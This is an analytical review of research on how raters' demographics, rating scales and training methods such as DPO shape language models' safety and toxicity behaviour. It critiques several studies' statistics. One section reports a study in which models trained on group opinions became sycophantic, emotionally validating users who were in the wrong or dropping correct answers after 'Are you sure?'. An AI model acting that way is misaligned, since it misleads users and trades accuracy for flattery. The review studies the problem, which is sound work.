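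The team reported differences as the probability that a randomly chosen member of one group gives a higher harm score than a randomly chosen member of another. A value of 0.5 means no difference.

| Comparison | Harm to the rater | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women higher than men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black higher than White | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Youngest higher than oldest | 0.503 | 0.502 |

All of these differences are statistically significant, including those by age, which are far too small to matter. With about 32,000 ratings, even very small differences will usually reach significance.

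The regression results from Ali and colleagues can be converted to roughly the same scale. For small effects in such a model, the probability is about 0.5 + b/6, where b is the logarithm of the odds ratio. The gender gap in toxicity is then 0.53, and the gap between Black and White participants in sensitivity, the largest that involves ethnicity, is 0.58. Two studies with different raters, material and questions therefore found demographic gaps of similar size, which is some reason to think that the gaps are both real and small.

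The groups in DIVE differed more about what harmed them personally than about what would harm other people. The same raters judged the same pictures for both questions, so the wording of the question affected the size of the gap. A developer who asks raters how other people would react may get more uniform data, even from a diverse pool.

Overall agreement in DIVE was 0.24 on a scale like Krippendorff's alpha. It was this low partly because the team favoured pictures on which trained safety raters had already disagreed. Ordinary pictures would presumably produce less disagreement.

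### Raters' implicit rules

Average ratings can show that two groups differ, but not what they differ about. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to work this out from the ratings alone. They listed features a conversation might have, such as "the user asks for advice" or "the model changes the subject", and had a language model mark which ones each DICES conversation had. For each rater, they then searched for a short set of rules that reproduced the rater's labels. One rule might label a conversation unsafe if it contains a false claim and the model changes the subject.

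They first tested the method on language models acting as raters. When they told one model to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, the inferred rules reflected the difference. Across five models and two datasets, the rules reproduced between 71% and 83% of the labels.

Applied to people, the method suggested three sources of disagreement:

- Some raters had misread the task. They marked conversations as unsafe because the user said something harmful, although the question was about the chatbot's reply.
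- The instructions left some cases open. Raters disagreed about whether a chatbot that changes the subject has responded safely to a hateful remark, and about whether it may ask a follow-up question.
- Some rules appeared for one demographic group and not another. In one conversation the user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied kindly and moved on to Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

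Misread instructions can affect any study of group differences. If one group is more likely to judge the entire conversation instead of the reply, its average rating will differ from other groups' even if their values are the same. Clearer instructions would remove that difference, and training a model to reflect it would be a mistake.

The evidence on group rules is the weakest part of the paper. Each group's rules came from its majority vote on only 350 conversations, and many combinations of features are possible, so two groups could get different rules by chance. Oesterling and colleagues checked that a group's distinctive rules applied to conversations on which it disagreed with another group. Repeating the analysis with randomly assembled groups, as Prabhakaran and colleagues did for agreement, would show how often distinctive rules appear by chance.

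### Predicting one person's rating

Inferring something about an individual from the average of their group is known as the ecological fallacy. The gender gap in the study by Ali and colleagues shows how little we may learn about a person from such an average. If 40% of women and 35% of men would call an answer toxic, the best guess for any woman or man is that they wouldn't. On the scale of the regression, gender accounts for about 0.3% of the variation in toxicity ratings. This figure treats the two genders as equally common and leaves out the variation between raters and contexts. Including that variation would make gender's share smaller.

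Orlikowski and colleagues used 111,780 toxicity ratings by 5,002 Americans to train and test a model that predicted each person's ratings of comments missing from that person's training data. The basic version had a separate output layer for every rater. A second version added a layer shared by everyone in the same demographic group. A third version also had these layers but assigned raters to groups at random, to check whether any improvement came from the demographics or just from having a larger model.

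| Raters | No groups | Real groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |

The scores are F1 scores, which account for both false positives and false negatives and have a maximum of 100. Real groups scored no higher than random ones. The results for age, education and sexual orientation were similar, and none of the differences was significant.

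This is strong evidence against using demographics to predict the ratings of people whose past ratings are available, but weaker evidence against other uses. The basic model was already trained on about 17 ratings from each person, which probably contain most of what their gender could add. Gender might still help a little in predicting the ratings of someone new. The experiment also used a broad notion of toxicity and looked at one characteristic at a time, whereas the clearest results in DICES came from combinations of characteristics. Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge both points and expect group information to help more when the comments are about the groups themselves.

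More recent work also suggests that demographics explain little of the variation. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Hu and Collier in which descriptions of the raters accounted for less than 10% of the variance in ratings. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) analysed labels of sexism in tweets with a regression that allowed for differences between tweets and between raters. Gender had no significant effect, while the variance between tweets was 33.7. This kind of regression fixes the leftover variance at 3.3, so the tweet mattered far more than chance variation. Such a large variance between tweets also suggests that raters were nearly unanimous about most of them, so any characteristic of the rater could have had little effect.

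*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) offers a useful way to think about these results. It splits each rating into three parts:

rating = average for the item + shift for the rater's demographic profile + personal remainder

The difference between groups' ratings can vary from item to item, so it could be large for a joke about one religion and zero for a swear word. A small average difference across a whole dataset can therefore hide large differences on a few items, and those may be the items a developer most needs to get right.

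Some of the differences between raters that their group doesn't explain come from inconsistent answers rather than stable opinions. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on disagreement among raters, cites a study of four tasks in which people gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time. Even the most detailed description of a rater could not predict this inconsistency.

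Small average differences between groups could still matter for training, because thousands of ratings tend to cancel out individual quirks but not tendencies that raters share.

### Whether group membership causes the difference

Researchers can't randomly assign gender or ethnicity, so they have to compare people who also differ in many other ways. Ali and colleagues adjust for five characteristics in their regression, but not for education, religion or experience of harassment, any of which might explain part of the gaps. They also assume that being conservative, for example, has the same effect in Germany as in the United States. The regression shows modest differences in averages and doesn't show what causes them, although Ali and colleagues say in their discussion that demographic groups "differ fundamentally in how they evaluate harm and emotional quality".

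Other researchers are more cautious. Aroyo and colleagues use demographics as a stand-in for social experiences that are hard to measure directly. Oesterling and colleagues decline to make causal claims and warn against using their group results to predict an individual's decisions.

If demographics are only a stand-in for experiences and attitudes, it may be better to measure those directly. Xu and Jurgens cite work in which moral values influenced judgments of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background did. *Who and What?* (2026) compared many characteristics of raters and found only two that predicted toxicity ratings in all three splits of its data. These were whether the person was fine with seeing the particular comment and whether they thought it should be removed. Neither is a demographic trait, but they don't explain much either, because wanting a comment removed is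 close to calling it toxic. The paper's results on experience are more informative. One of the effects that held up in more than one split combined having been the target of toxic comments with views on whether technology benefits society.

If people rate insults more strictly because they have been harassed, then recruiting equal numbers of men and women could still produce a pool with too few people who have been harassed. A developer could ask raters about harassment directly, but that question is more intrusive than asking about gender, and some people would decline to answer.

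Experiments could partly explain the gap between women's and men's ratings by varying who is insulted. Researchers could write two versions of each insult, one aimed at women and one at men, and show each rater one of them at random. If women were stricter than men only about the insults aimed at women, the gap would reflect a reaction to being attacked. If they were stricter about both, it would reflect a lower tolerance for rudeness in general. The difference matters for a chatbot that talks about many subjects.

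### Language models as demographic raters

*Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues, 2026) provides little support for replacing human raters with language models told to answer as members of different groups, though this would be much cheaper than recruiting hundreds of people from 30 groups. The paper's benchmark, Demo-SafetyBench, attaches a demographic description to each prompt from DICES. GPT-4o and two smaller models then scored each prompt from 0 to 1 for how unsafe it was.

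The most basic problem is that the team did not compare the scores with the human ratings in DICES. They left people out on purpose, to avoid subjectivity and demographic imbalance among raters, but such a benchmark needs to reproduce that subjectivity. The instruction to assess the safety of a query "under the given demographic context" is also ambiguous, because the context could be read as describing the person asking the question instead of the person judging it.

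The scores barely depended on the description. GPT-4o's scores averaged 0.41 for prompts labelled male and 0.39 for those labelled female, and averaged over the three models, no group was more than 0.06 from the overall mean. These small differences don't fit the paper's reported demographic sensitivity, which is the average squared distance of the group means from the overall mean. Distances of up to 0.06 would give at most 0.0036, but the paper reports 0.119 for GPT-4o in one place and 0.092 in another. It is also unclear how the dataset could have 43,050 prompts after the removal of near-duplicates, since the part of DICES with 43,050 rows contains only 350 different conversations, each repeated for 123 raters.

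Better execution would fix these problems, but not the lack of variety within groups. The models ran at temperature 0, so two simulated raters with the same description would give identical answers to the same prompt. Krippendorff's alpha among those raters would be 1, compared with 0.33 to 0.44 for the human raters in Ali and colleagues' study. Adding randomness would produce some variation, but not necessarily the kind found among people. Brown and colleagues cite a study in which models playing assigned personas gave political opinions that varied significantly less than those of the population they were meant to represent.

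Brown and colleagues also tested models without personas, comparing labels from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash with human labels on four tasks involving toxicity, offensiveness and politeness. The models agreed about equally often with men and other raters, with White and non-White raters, and with raters with and without a degree. The best predictor of agreement was whether the human raters agreed among themselves. These results are mildly reassuring about whether model judges favor one group, but they don't show that the models understand how groups differ, because any rater who stays close to the general consensus will agree about equally with every group.

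A more promising approach is to train a model on real ratings from each group and test it on ratings it hasn't seen. One model in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* receives a post and a rater's profile, and predicts whether people with that profile would rate the post lower than, the same as or higher than the crowd. Learning these differences takes many human ratings per item. The three datasets in the paper average 81, 33 and 9. Such a model could help a developer learn more from a diverse pool of raters, but the developer would still have to recruit them.

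## Whether models trained on different groups behave differently

Average ratings differ slightly between groups of raters, but individuals within each group differ a great deal, so models trained on different groups' ratings may not behave differently. Ali and colleagues tested this in their first experiment by comparing models trained on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. For each pair of groups, they took equal numbers of ratings from each, used DPO to train a separate version of each of the seven models on each group's ratings, and had GPT-4o-mini score the models' answers. They used toxicity ratings for the gender comparison and emotional-awareness ratings for the other two, because the groups' average ratings had differed on those dimensions.

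| Trained on ratings from | Compared with | Measure | Pooled difference | p | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | Toxicity | −0.035 | 0.002 | −0.057 to −0.013 |
| Liberals | Conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | 0.010 | +0.012 to +0.086 |
| White participants | Black participants | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | 0.001 | +0.019 to +0.073 |

The intervals here are calculated from the p-values. Emotional awareness was a yes-or-no score, so a difference of 0.049 means about five more answers in every hundred counted as emotionally aware. The difference of 0.035 in toxicity, a continuous score, could come from many answers being slightly less toxic or from a few being much less toxic.

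### How large the differences are

Ali and colleagues write that technical choices had stronger effects than the choice of raters. The table shows their rater comparisons alongside the other differences they measured. All figures are absolute values, and a dash means that the comparison was not a main result for that measure.

| Comparison | Toxicity | Emotional awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Women's or men's ratings | 0.035 | – |
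| Liberals' or conservatives' ratings | – | 0.049 |
| White or Black participants' ratings | – | 0.046 |
| Five-step or two-step scale | 0.044 | – |
| Every rating or majority vote | 0.084 | – |
| Every rating or unanimous ratings only | 0.203 | – |
| DPO or GRPO, trained on both dimensions | 0.139 | 0.055 |
| Default DPO training or none | 0.242 | 0.083 |

The claim is mostly right for toxicity. Training on women's ratings instead of men's affected toxicity about a seventh as much as training at all. The choice of algorithm and the rule for handling disagreements both had much larger effects, while the rating scale had about the same effect. The claim seems weaker for emotional awareness, where the gap between the models trained on liberals' and conservatives' ratings was more than half as large as the improvement from training on everyone's ratings, and nearly as large as the gap between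 DPO and GRPO. The choice of raters may therefore matter a good deal for qualities that training improves only a little.

In every comparison, the choice of rater group had no significant effect on the dimension the models weren't trained on. Models trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings showed similar emotional awareness (p = 0.860). Models trained on emotional-awareness ratings had similar toxicity whether the raters were liberal or conservative (p = 0.500), or White or Black (p = 0.880). Ali and colleagues conclude that training on a group's ratings caused no unintended changes in other behaviour.

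That conclusion is too strong, because a large p-value is compatible with a small difference, and toxicity and emotional awareness are connected in training. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.068, compared with 0.083 for training on emotional-awareness ratings. Each group's ratings therefore probably changed both dimensions, with unintended changes of similar size for the two groups in each comparison.

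### Generous raters and lower scores

Models trained on ratings from conservative and Black participants scored lower on emotional awareness than models trained on ratings from liberal and White participants, even though the conservative and Black participants had seen more emotional awareness in the answers.

This is less surprising given that DPO uses ratings only to decide which of two answers is better. Suppose a liberal rates two answers 2 and 4 for emotional awareness, and a conservative rates them 3 and 5. Both prefer the second answer, so their ratings produce the same preference pair. A group's tendency to give higher ratings therefore doesn't train the model to be more or less emotionally aware.

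In all three comparisons, the model trained on the stricter group's ratings scored better. Women were stricter about toxicity than men, and liberal and White participants were stricter about emotional awareness than conservative and Black participants, respectively. With only three comparisons, this could easily be a coincidence (three coin tosses all come up heads one time in eight). A difference in strictness alone can't explain the pattern, because it doesn't change the order of the answers. There are at least four possible explanations, and each could be tested.

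**Generous ratings may separate good answers from worse ones less sharply, but the measured differences in generosity seem too small to create many extra ties.** The scale stops at 5, so if a liberal rates two answers 4 and 5, a conservative who is one step more generous has to give both a 5, which removes a comparison between a good answer and a better one.

Variation in generosity within a group could be a bigger problem, since an answer can win simply by getting a more generous rater. Ali and colleagues report agreement within groups only for toxicity, where conservatives agreed with each other a little less than liberals did, but Black participants agreed more than White participants did. If either version of this explanation is right, the lower-scoring model should have changed less during training, and its group's data should contain more ties or more contradictory pairs. The paper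 reports only the differences between the groups' models, but the team's public repository has the results for each model.

**GPT-4o-mini's scores may reflect one group's idea of emotional awareness.** Perhaps conservatives value practical advice in reply to an upset user, and liberals value an acknowledgement of the user's feelings. If GPT-4o-mini also favors acknowledgement, it will score the liberal version higher even if each version has learned its own group's preferences equally well. In that case, the conservative version should have changed as much as the liberal one, but in a different direction, and conservatives should prefer its answers.

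Evidence on whether model judges favour particular groups is mixed. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared language models' content-moderation judgments with those of human raters and found that the models were usually closest to women aged 30 to 50 in Oceania and farthest from men aged 18 to 30 in sub-Saharan Africa. But this pattern depended on the dataset used to profile the models. When the profiles and the human raters came from the same dataset, the closest group varied from model to model. Brown and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini agreed about equally with different groups, which gives some reassurance about the gender comparison, but their tasks didn't include emotional awareness.

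**The smaller subsets may be too noisy.** The 138 Black participants supplied few ratings, and the team cut the White subset to match. The loss of preference pairs is probably worse than the loss of ratings, because the number of possible comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of ratings. Suppose that the pool held all five answers to every prompt, and that the team matched every rating with every rating of a different answer to the same prompt. The number of comparisons, including ties, would then be:

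| Ratings from | Ratings available | Possible comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 5,475 | about 34,000 |
| Men | 2,550 | about 7,400 |
| Conservatives | 1,040 | about 1,200 |
| Black participants | 690 | about 540 |

Black participants gave an eighth of the ratings but would supply only about a sixtieth of the comparisons. A different 138 people, or the same people rating different answers, might well have produced a model with a different score.

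The p-values don't account for chance differences between the subsets of raters. All seven models learned from the same two subsets in each comparison, so a quirk in the White or Black subset would push all seven in the same direction and look like a consistent effect. This may be why the smallest p-value comes from the smallest subsets. Dividing the raters into two random groups of the same size, training a model on each, and repeating this several times would show how large a gap arises by chance. If random groups often differed by 0.046, chance would be enough to explain the gap between White and Black participants.

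**Ethnicity may be confounded with country.** The team matched the groups by number of ratings but does not describe matching them by country, gender or politics. If most of the Black participants lived in the United States, as is likely, while many of the White participants lived in Germany, the comparison was partly between Americans and Germans. The Germans had read machine translations, which sometimes changed the tone. The regression on the ratings adjusted for country and found no significant difference between the countries in emotional awareness, which makes this explanation less likely. However, the training data were not adjusted for country. If country were responsible, the gap would shrink when both subsets contained only Americans.

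The gap between White and Black participants seems most likely to be noise, because there was so little data. The gender result deserves more confidence because it is based on perhaps fourteen times as many comparisons. Without further tests, it is hard to tell whether the gap between liberals and conservatives comes from noise or from different standards.

Ali and colleagues describe the higher scores as improvements, but they are improvements in emotional awareness only by GPT-4o-mini's standard. The experiment doesn't show that conservative or Black participants would find the models trained on their own group's ratings less emotionally aware, and they might find them more so.

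### Opinions and sycophancy

Researchers can use large opinion surveys when raters are scarce. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, used survey answers from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, to adapt four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to 13 demographic groups. The groups differed by party, gender, education, income or marital status.

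A language model rewrote each survey question as a user message and wrote replies arguing for each possible answer. In each preference pair, the better reply defended the group's most common answer and the worse reply defended a different one. Democrats and Republicans each had 28,170 pairs, based on the same 939 questions, and women and men each had 13,500. The study has much more data per group than the experiment by Ali and colleagues, but the data come from people's opinions on issues, not their ratings of a chatbot's answers.

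Zhao and colleagues compared three methods: a prompt that described the user, for example as a Republican; supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate the better reply and ignores the worse one; and DPO. They then asked the models 265 new questions and counted how often the model's preferred answer was the group's most common one. Averaged over all models and groups, this happened 40% of the time without adaptation, 41% with the prompt, 45% with SFT and 47% with DPO. The small gain from the prompt is unsurprising, because the prompt described the user but didn't ask the model to answer as that person would.

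The same amount of training improved the match with some groups more than others. With DPO, the match with Democrats rose from 40% to 53%, and the match with Republicans from 35% to 42%. The match with women rose by 9 percentage points, and the match with men by 3. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models may already have leaned towards Democratic opinions, which would make them easier to move in that direction, but they didn't test this.

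Unlike Ali and colleagues, they checked whether the models had learned a particular group's opinions. On questions where two groups' most common answers differed, a model trained with DPO chose its own group's answer 41% of the time and the other group's 28% of the time. Before training, both figures were 29%. If training had merely made the models favour popular answers, both figures should have risen.

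The study's main purpose was to test whether this training also changed sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. One test used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every poster in the test to be in the wrong. A language model rated the tested models' replies from 1 to 5 for how much they affirmed the poster emotionally, how much they hedged, and how fully they accepted the poster's account. Other tests used factual questions, some with a misleading hint from the user and some followed by "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

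None of the test questions named a demographic group. In a sample of posts that the team checked, readers could still guess the author's gender from about 18% but politics from fewer than 1%, so the political comparison is the least confounded by such clues. The table gives the results for DPO, averaged over the four models.

| Measure | Trained on Democrats' answers | Trained on Republicans' answers |
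|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation (1–5) | 2.93 | 2.66 |
| Hedging (1–5) | 3.23 | 3.32 |
| Acceptance of the author's account (1–5) | 4.39 | 4.41 |
| Accuracy lost to misleading hints | 4.3 points | 5.7 points |
| Average change in accuracy after any hint | 4.2 points | 2.5 points |
| Questions on which a right answer became wrong after "Are you sure?" | 10% | 13% |
| Overall gain in accuracy after "Are you sure?" | 7.9 points | 3.7 points |

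The Democratic version was more validating in all four models, by between 0.12 and 0.36 points. It was also less likely to abandon a right answer when the user objected. The first change is more sycophantic and the second is less, so a single average score would hide both. Across all 13 groups, only three of the seven measures differed by group more than chance would explain: emotional validation and the two based on "Are you sure?"

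One of the Reddit posts shows how emotional validation can differ from agreement. A father had refused to let his 14-year-old daughter join an astronomy club. The model trained on Democrats' answers called him a concerned and involved parent, then questioned his reasons. The model trained on Republicans' answers told him he had done nothing wrong, but less warmly, and scored lower on validation. The most similar item in the training data was a survey question about whether society encourages girls enough. Democrats had most often answered "too little emphasis" and Republicans "about right". Both models may simply have applied the opinions in their training data to a new case. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some of what they measured is probably a change in values rather than in deference to the user.

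In two studies with very different training data, an automatic judge rated models trained on the more liberal group as warmer. This slightly strengthens the case that the political difference in the first study is real. It also raises the possibility that GPT-4o-mini gave answers credit for emotional awareness when they took the user's side, which isn't obviously an improvement when the user asks why women are such a nuisance.

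The training method also mattered. DPO matched the group's opinions better than SFT in 83% of the 52 combinations of model and group, usually with smaller side effects. SFT reduced hedging in every combination, by more than a full point on the five-point scale. In one model, OLMo-3-7B, misleading hints lowered accuracy by 11.9 points after SFT and 4.2 after DPO. A likely reason is that DPO penalises departures from the reference model and SFT doesn't.

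Zhao and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the differences between groups may come from randomness in training. This is less likely for the political results, which were consistent across four models, than for the smaller differences by income or education. Zhao and colleagues recommend a control with randomly assembled groups, but neither they nor Ali and colleagues ran one.

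### Asking people about their country's model

Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, came closer to asking a group's members what they thought of a model trained on that group's data. They selected 100 people from each of 20 countries in the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 92 countries, to match the national mix of sex, age and education. They used language models to turn each person's survey answers into requests for advice, each with one reply that fitted the person's values and one that didn't. They then used DPO to train separate versions of Llama-3.1-8B for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, with about 18,000 pairs of replies for each.

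The human test involved 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan. Each person read ten dilemmas, such as whether to compete with colleagues for a promotion, with replies from two models in random order. For each dilemma, they judged which reply was more typical of values commonly held in their country.

| Probability of choosing the country's model | India | Brazil | Japan | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
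| Over the untrained model | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Over a model trained on Community Alignment | 0.62 | 0.52 | – | 0.57 |

Compared with the untrained model, the results for India and Japan were significant, but the result for Brazil was not. Compared with the model trained on Community Alignment, an existing collection of human preferences from five countries, only the result for India was significant.

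These figures overstate how often people would notice a difference in ordinary use, because the team chose the 36 dilemmas on which an automatic judge had found the largest gaps between the two models. That choice made sense for testing whether people could recognise the difference, but on most dilemmas the replies would have been more alike.

People may also consider a reply typical of their country without liking it. One Japanese participant wrote that Japanese society emphasises harmony, but that they personally cared more about individual expression. Agarwal and colleagues asked which reply better matched people's own values, but left those answers out of the paper because the sample was too small to represent a country. The sample was also unrepresentative, since 53 of the 68 Indian participants were men and 52 were under 30. The study therefore shows that people can recognise their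 country's supposed values in a model, but not that they feel the model represents them.

The five trained models also remained very similar. The team compared them on nine cultural dimensions, such as assertiveness and attitudes to hierarchy, and took the countries' real scores from a separate international survey. On a seven-point scale, two countries differed by 0.494 points on average, but their models differed by only 0.089, or 18% as much. With SFT instead of DPO, the figure was 23% after one pass through the data and 30% after two. DPO may therefore carry over only a small part of a difference between groups, which would fit the small effects that Ali and colleagues found.

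Answers about gender equality hardly changed. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that matching some countries' attitudes would require replies that conflict with the model's existing safety training, such as agreeing that men should have more right to a job than women. This conflict would be smaller in the uncensored models that Ali and colleagues used, so those models may show larger differences between groups on questions about gender than a commercial chatbot would.

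The similarity of the five models also makes the human test harder to interpret, because participants never compared their own country's model with another country's. All five may have moved in the same direction, for example towards family and community, that people in India and Japan each recognised as their own. Training on the survey data brought the model 18% closer to India's scores, compared with 7% for the same number of examples built from invented Indian characters without survey answers, so the survey answers did add something. Testing whether they added something distinctively Indian would require showing Indian participants the Indian model's replies beside the Japanese model's.

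## How the rating scale affects what the model learns

After choosing the raters, a developer has to decide what to ask them. The table shows four kinds of question about an insulting answer B and a milder answer A.

| Question | Possible reply | What the reply leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Is B toxic? | Yes | How toxic B is |
| How far do you agree that B is toxic? | Strongly agree | Whether other raters mean the same by "strongly agree" |
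| Which answer is less toxic? | A | Whether either answer is acceptable |
| How much less toxic is it? | Much less | Whether either answer is acceptable, and what "much" means |

Raters who judge one answer at a time need a shared standard, because the developer will later compare ratings from different people. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with a language model that rated text from 0 to 10. The instructions had to define the scale and discourage middling scores, because otherwise the ratings clustered between 5 and 7. Having the model choose between two texts required no such scale, but took 32,000 calls instead of 2,400.

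Asking raters to choose between two answers has a different weakness. If both answers are insults, the rater must still pick one, and DPO will then make that insult more likely relative to the other. Asking whether each answer is toxic would show that neither is acceptable.

### What a coarser scale loses

A coarser scale produces more ties, which standard DPO can't use. Suppose raters use all five steps equally often and a developer compares every rating with every rating of a different answer to the same prompt. The table shows what would happen to the comparisons on each scale.

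| Scale | Lost to neutral ratings | Tied | Usable pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| Three steps (disagree, neutral, agree) | 0% | 36% | 64% |
| Two steps, with neutral ratings dropped | 36% | 32% | 32% |

Merging the five steps of a rating scale into two can turn a preference into a tie but can't reverse it. The five-step scale therefore yields every usable pair that the two-step scale does, with the same preferred response, plus some extra pairs. Under standard DPO, those extra pairs are the only benefit of the finer scale.

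The extra pairs are also the least decisive, such as "agree" against "strongly agree", and some developers prefer not to train on such pairs. For Llama 3, Meta had raters use a four-level scale to say how much better one answer was than the other, according to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024). Meta then treated the top two levels as the same and discarded the pairs rated at the lower two.

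### Five, three and two steps in the study by Ali and colleagues

In their second experiment, Ali and colleagues trained the seven models on three versions of the toxicity ratings. The MMLU column shows the unweighted average change across the seven models.

| Scale | Pooled effect on toxicity | Average change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Five steps | −0.242 | +0.1 points |
| Three steps | −0.225 | −0.2 points |
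| Two steps | −0.198 | −0.5 points |

The MMLU changes are too small to mean much. Ali and colleagues describe the five-step scale as 22% more effective than the two-step one at reducing toxicity. The reductions were 0.242 and 0.198, a gap of only 0.044 on a toxicity score that runs from 0 to 1. The reported p-value implies a 95% interval for the gap of about 0.009 to 0.079, so the true advantage could be from about 5% to 40%.

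Raters in the study used only a five-step scale. The team converted their ratings to three-step and two-step versions, dropping the neutral ratings from the two-step version. A real yes-or-no question would have made neutral raters choose a side, keeping opinions that the conversion discarded. In the example above, it might have made half of the comparisons usable instead of 32%. Yes-or-no questions are probably also quicker to answer, so the same budget might pay for more of them. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion may not preserve what raters meant, and recommend collecting ratings separately on each scale.

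The experiment may therefore show only that DPO works better with more pairs. The results fit this explanation reasonably well. Going from five steps to three worsened the result by 0.017, and going from three to two, which removed the neutral ratings, worsened it by 0.027. In the example, the second change also removes more pairs than the first.

The team could test this explanation by training on a random sample of the five-step pairs, equal in number to the two-step pairs. If toxicity fell by about 0.198, the number of pairs would explain the whole advantage. A larger fall would suggest that the fine distinctions themselves help. A smaller fall would suggest that near-ties are worse training data than decisive pairs, and that a developer should collect more decisive pairs instead of using a finer scale.

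Ali and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler as consistent with their result. But as they describe it, that study compared five-point ratings with choices between two outputs, not rating scales with different numbers of steps.

The p-values are also odd. Ali and colleagues report p = 0.0141 for the gap between five steps and two, and p = 0.0140 for the gap between five steps and three, although the first gap is 2.6 times as large. This is possible only if the standard error is about 0.018 for the larger gap and 0.007 for the smaller one. Their formula adds the variances of the two conditions, so the five-step and three-step results would each need a standard error below 0.007. With seven models, the individual models' reductions would then typically lie within about 0.02 of their average, which is hard to believe of models that differ so much in size and ability.

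If both gaps had the same standard error, the p-value for five steps against three would be about 0.34. The reported value may be a typing error, especially since the paper says the five-step scale only "marginally" outperformed the three-step one. Until someone checks the reported value against the results for each model, this experiment gives little reason to prefer five steps to three.

### When ratings and choices conflict

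All three versions in that experiment came from ratings of single answers. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested whether people would prefer the same answers if they compared them directly. Alpaca-7B, an early open model trained to follow instructions, wrote five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions. Human raters and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored single answers from 1 to 7 and separately picked the better of two answers or marked them equal. The team then checked whether the answer with the higher score was also the one picked.

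| Result | People (500 comparisons) | GPT-3.5-Turbo (about 42,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and choices agreed | 41% | 42% |
| One gave a tie and the other a winner | 45% | 49% |
| They gave opposite winners | 14% | 9% |

Bansal and colleagues report that the two methods disagree 60% of the time, but most of these disagreements involve a tie. When both methods produced a winner, the winners differed in 34% of cases for human raters and 38% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Those rates are still high, since choosing at random would give 50%.

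Some of this conflict is ordinary disagreement between people. The team also compared one person's choices with the combined verdict of three others, counting half a match when only one side called a tie. The two matched 62.7% of the time. By the same measure, people's ratings and choices matched 63% of the time, so the human data don't clearly show more conflict than one would expect from asking different people the same question. Disagreement between people can't explain the conflict in GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgments, but that model was often inconsistent even within one format. The team recorded a tie when swapping the order of the answers changed its choice.

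People also don't necessarily make finer distinctions when a scale has more steps. About 80% of answers scored above the midpoint of the seven-step scale, which left only three steps to tell them apart. People's ratings produced ties in 41% of comparisons, while their direct choices produced ties in 31%.

Using the two kinds of data to select answers gives better evidence that the question matters. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca-7B. People compared the selected answers with those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, on 553 new instructions. The table shows how much the selection raised Alpaca's win rate.

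| How people judged the answers | Selection trained on ratings | Selection trained on choices |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two answers | +5.3 points | +11.2 points |
| Rating each answer | +5.0 points | +4.3 points |

Training on choices looks twice as good as training on ratings when people evaluate the results by choosing, but about the same when they evaluate by rating. In the study by Ali and colleagues, both the raters and GPT-4o-mini judged one answer at a time, so people comparing two of the trained models side by side might see differences larger or smaller than the differences in toxicity scores.

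It is less clear why the two kinds of judgment differ. They conflicted more often when the answers were close in quality. Bansal and colleagues say that people rated denser answers higher but favoured accuracy when choosing. In one of their examples, though, the people who chose preferred the denser answer, while the people who rated marked it down.

### Training on the strength of a preference

A finer scale could help more if the training used the strength of each preference. Liu and colleagues replace the winner in each pair with a number Z between 0 and 1. For example, "A is better" might count as 1, "A is slightly better" as 0.75 and "about the same" as 0.5. The loss becomes

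loss = −Z log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − Z) log σ(r(B) − r(A))

If Z is 1, this is the usual loss, which keeps falling as the gap between the rewards grows. If Z is 0.75, the loss is lowest when the model gives A a 75% chance of being preferred, so a mild preference produces only a moderate gap. Ties can also be used, because Z = 0.5 trains the model to give the two answers equal rewards. The same formula works for DPO, with DPO's implicit rewards in place of r.

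The theory requires an unbiasedness condition, which is that for any two answers, the average Z across raters must equal the share of the population that prefers A. The table shows one way to meet this condition on each scale when that share is 80%.

| Labels available | How raters might use them | Average Z | Variance of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 80% "A", 20% "B" | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Three | 60% "A", 40% "same" | 0.8 | 0.06 |
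| Five | 20% "A is better", 80% "A is slightly better" | 0.8 | 0.01 |

The average is the same on every scale, so with unlimited data, all three would produce the same model. With limited data, the finer labels are less noisy. Liu and colleagues measure this advantage with Rademacher complexity, which is how well a family of models can fit pure noise. They prove that it is no higher for any scale that meets the condition than for two labels. A lower value gives a stronger guarantee that what a model learned from its training data will hold for new data. The theorem doesn't establish how much more accurate the model will be.

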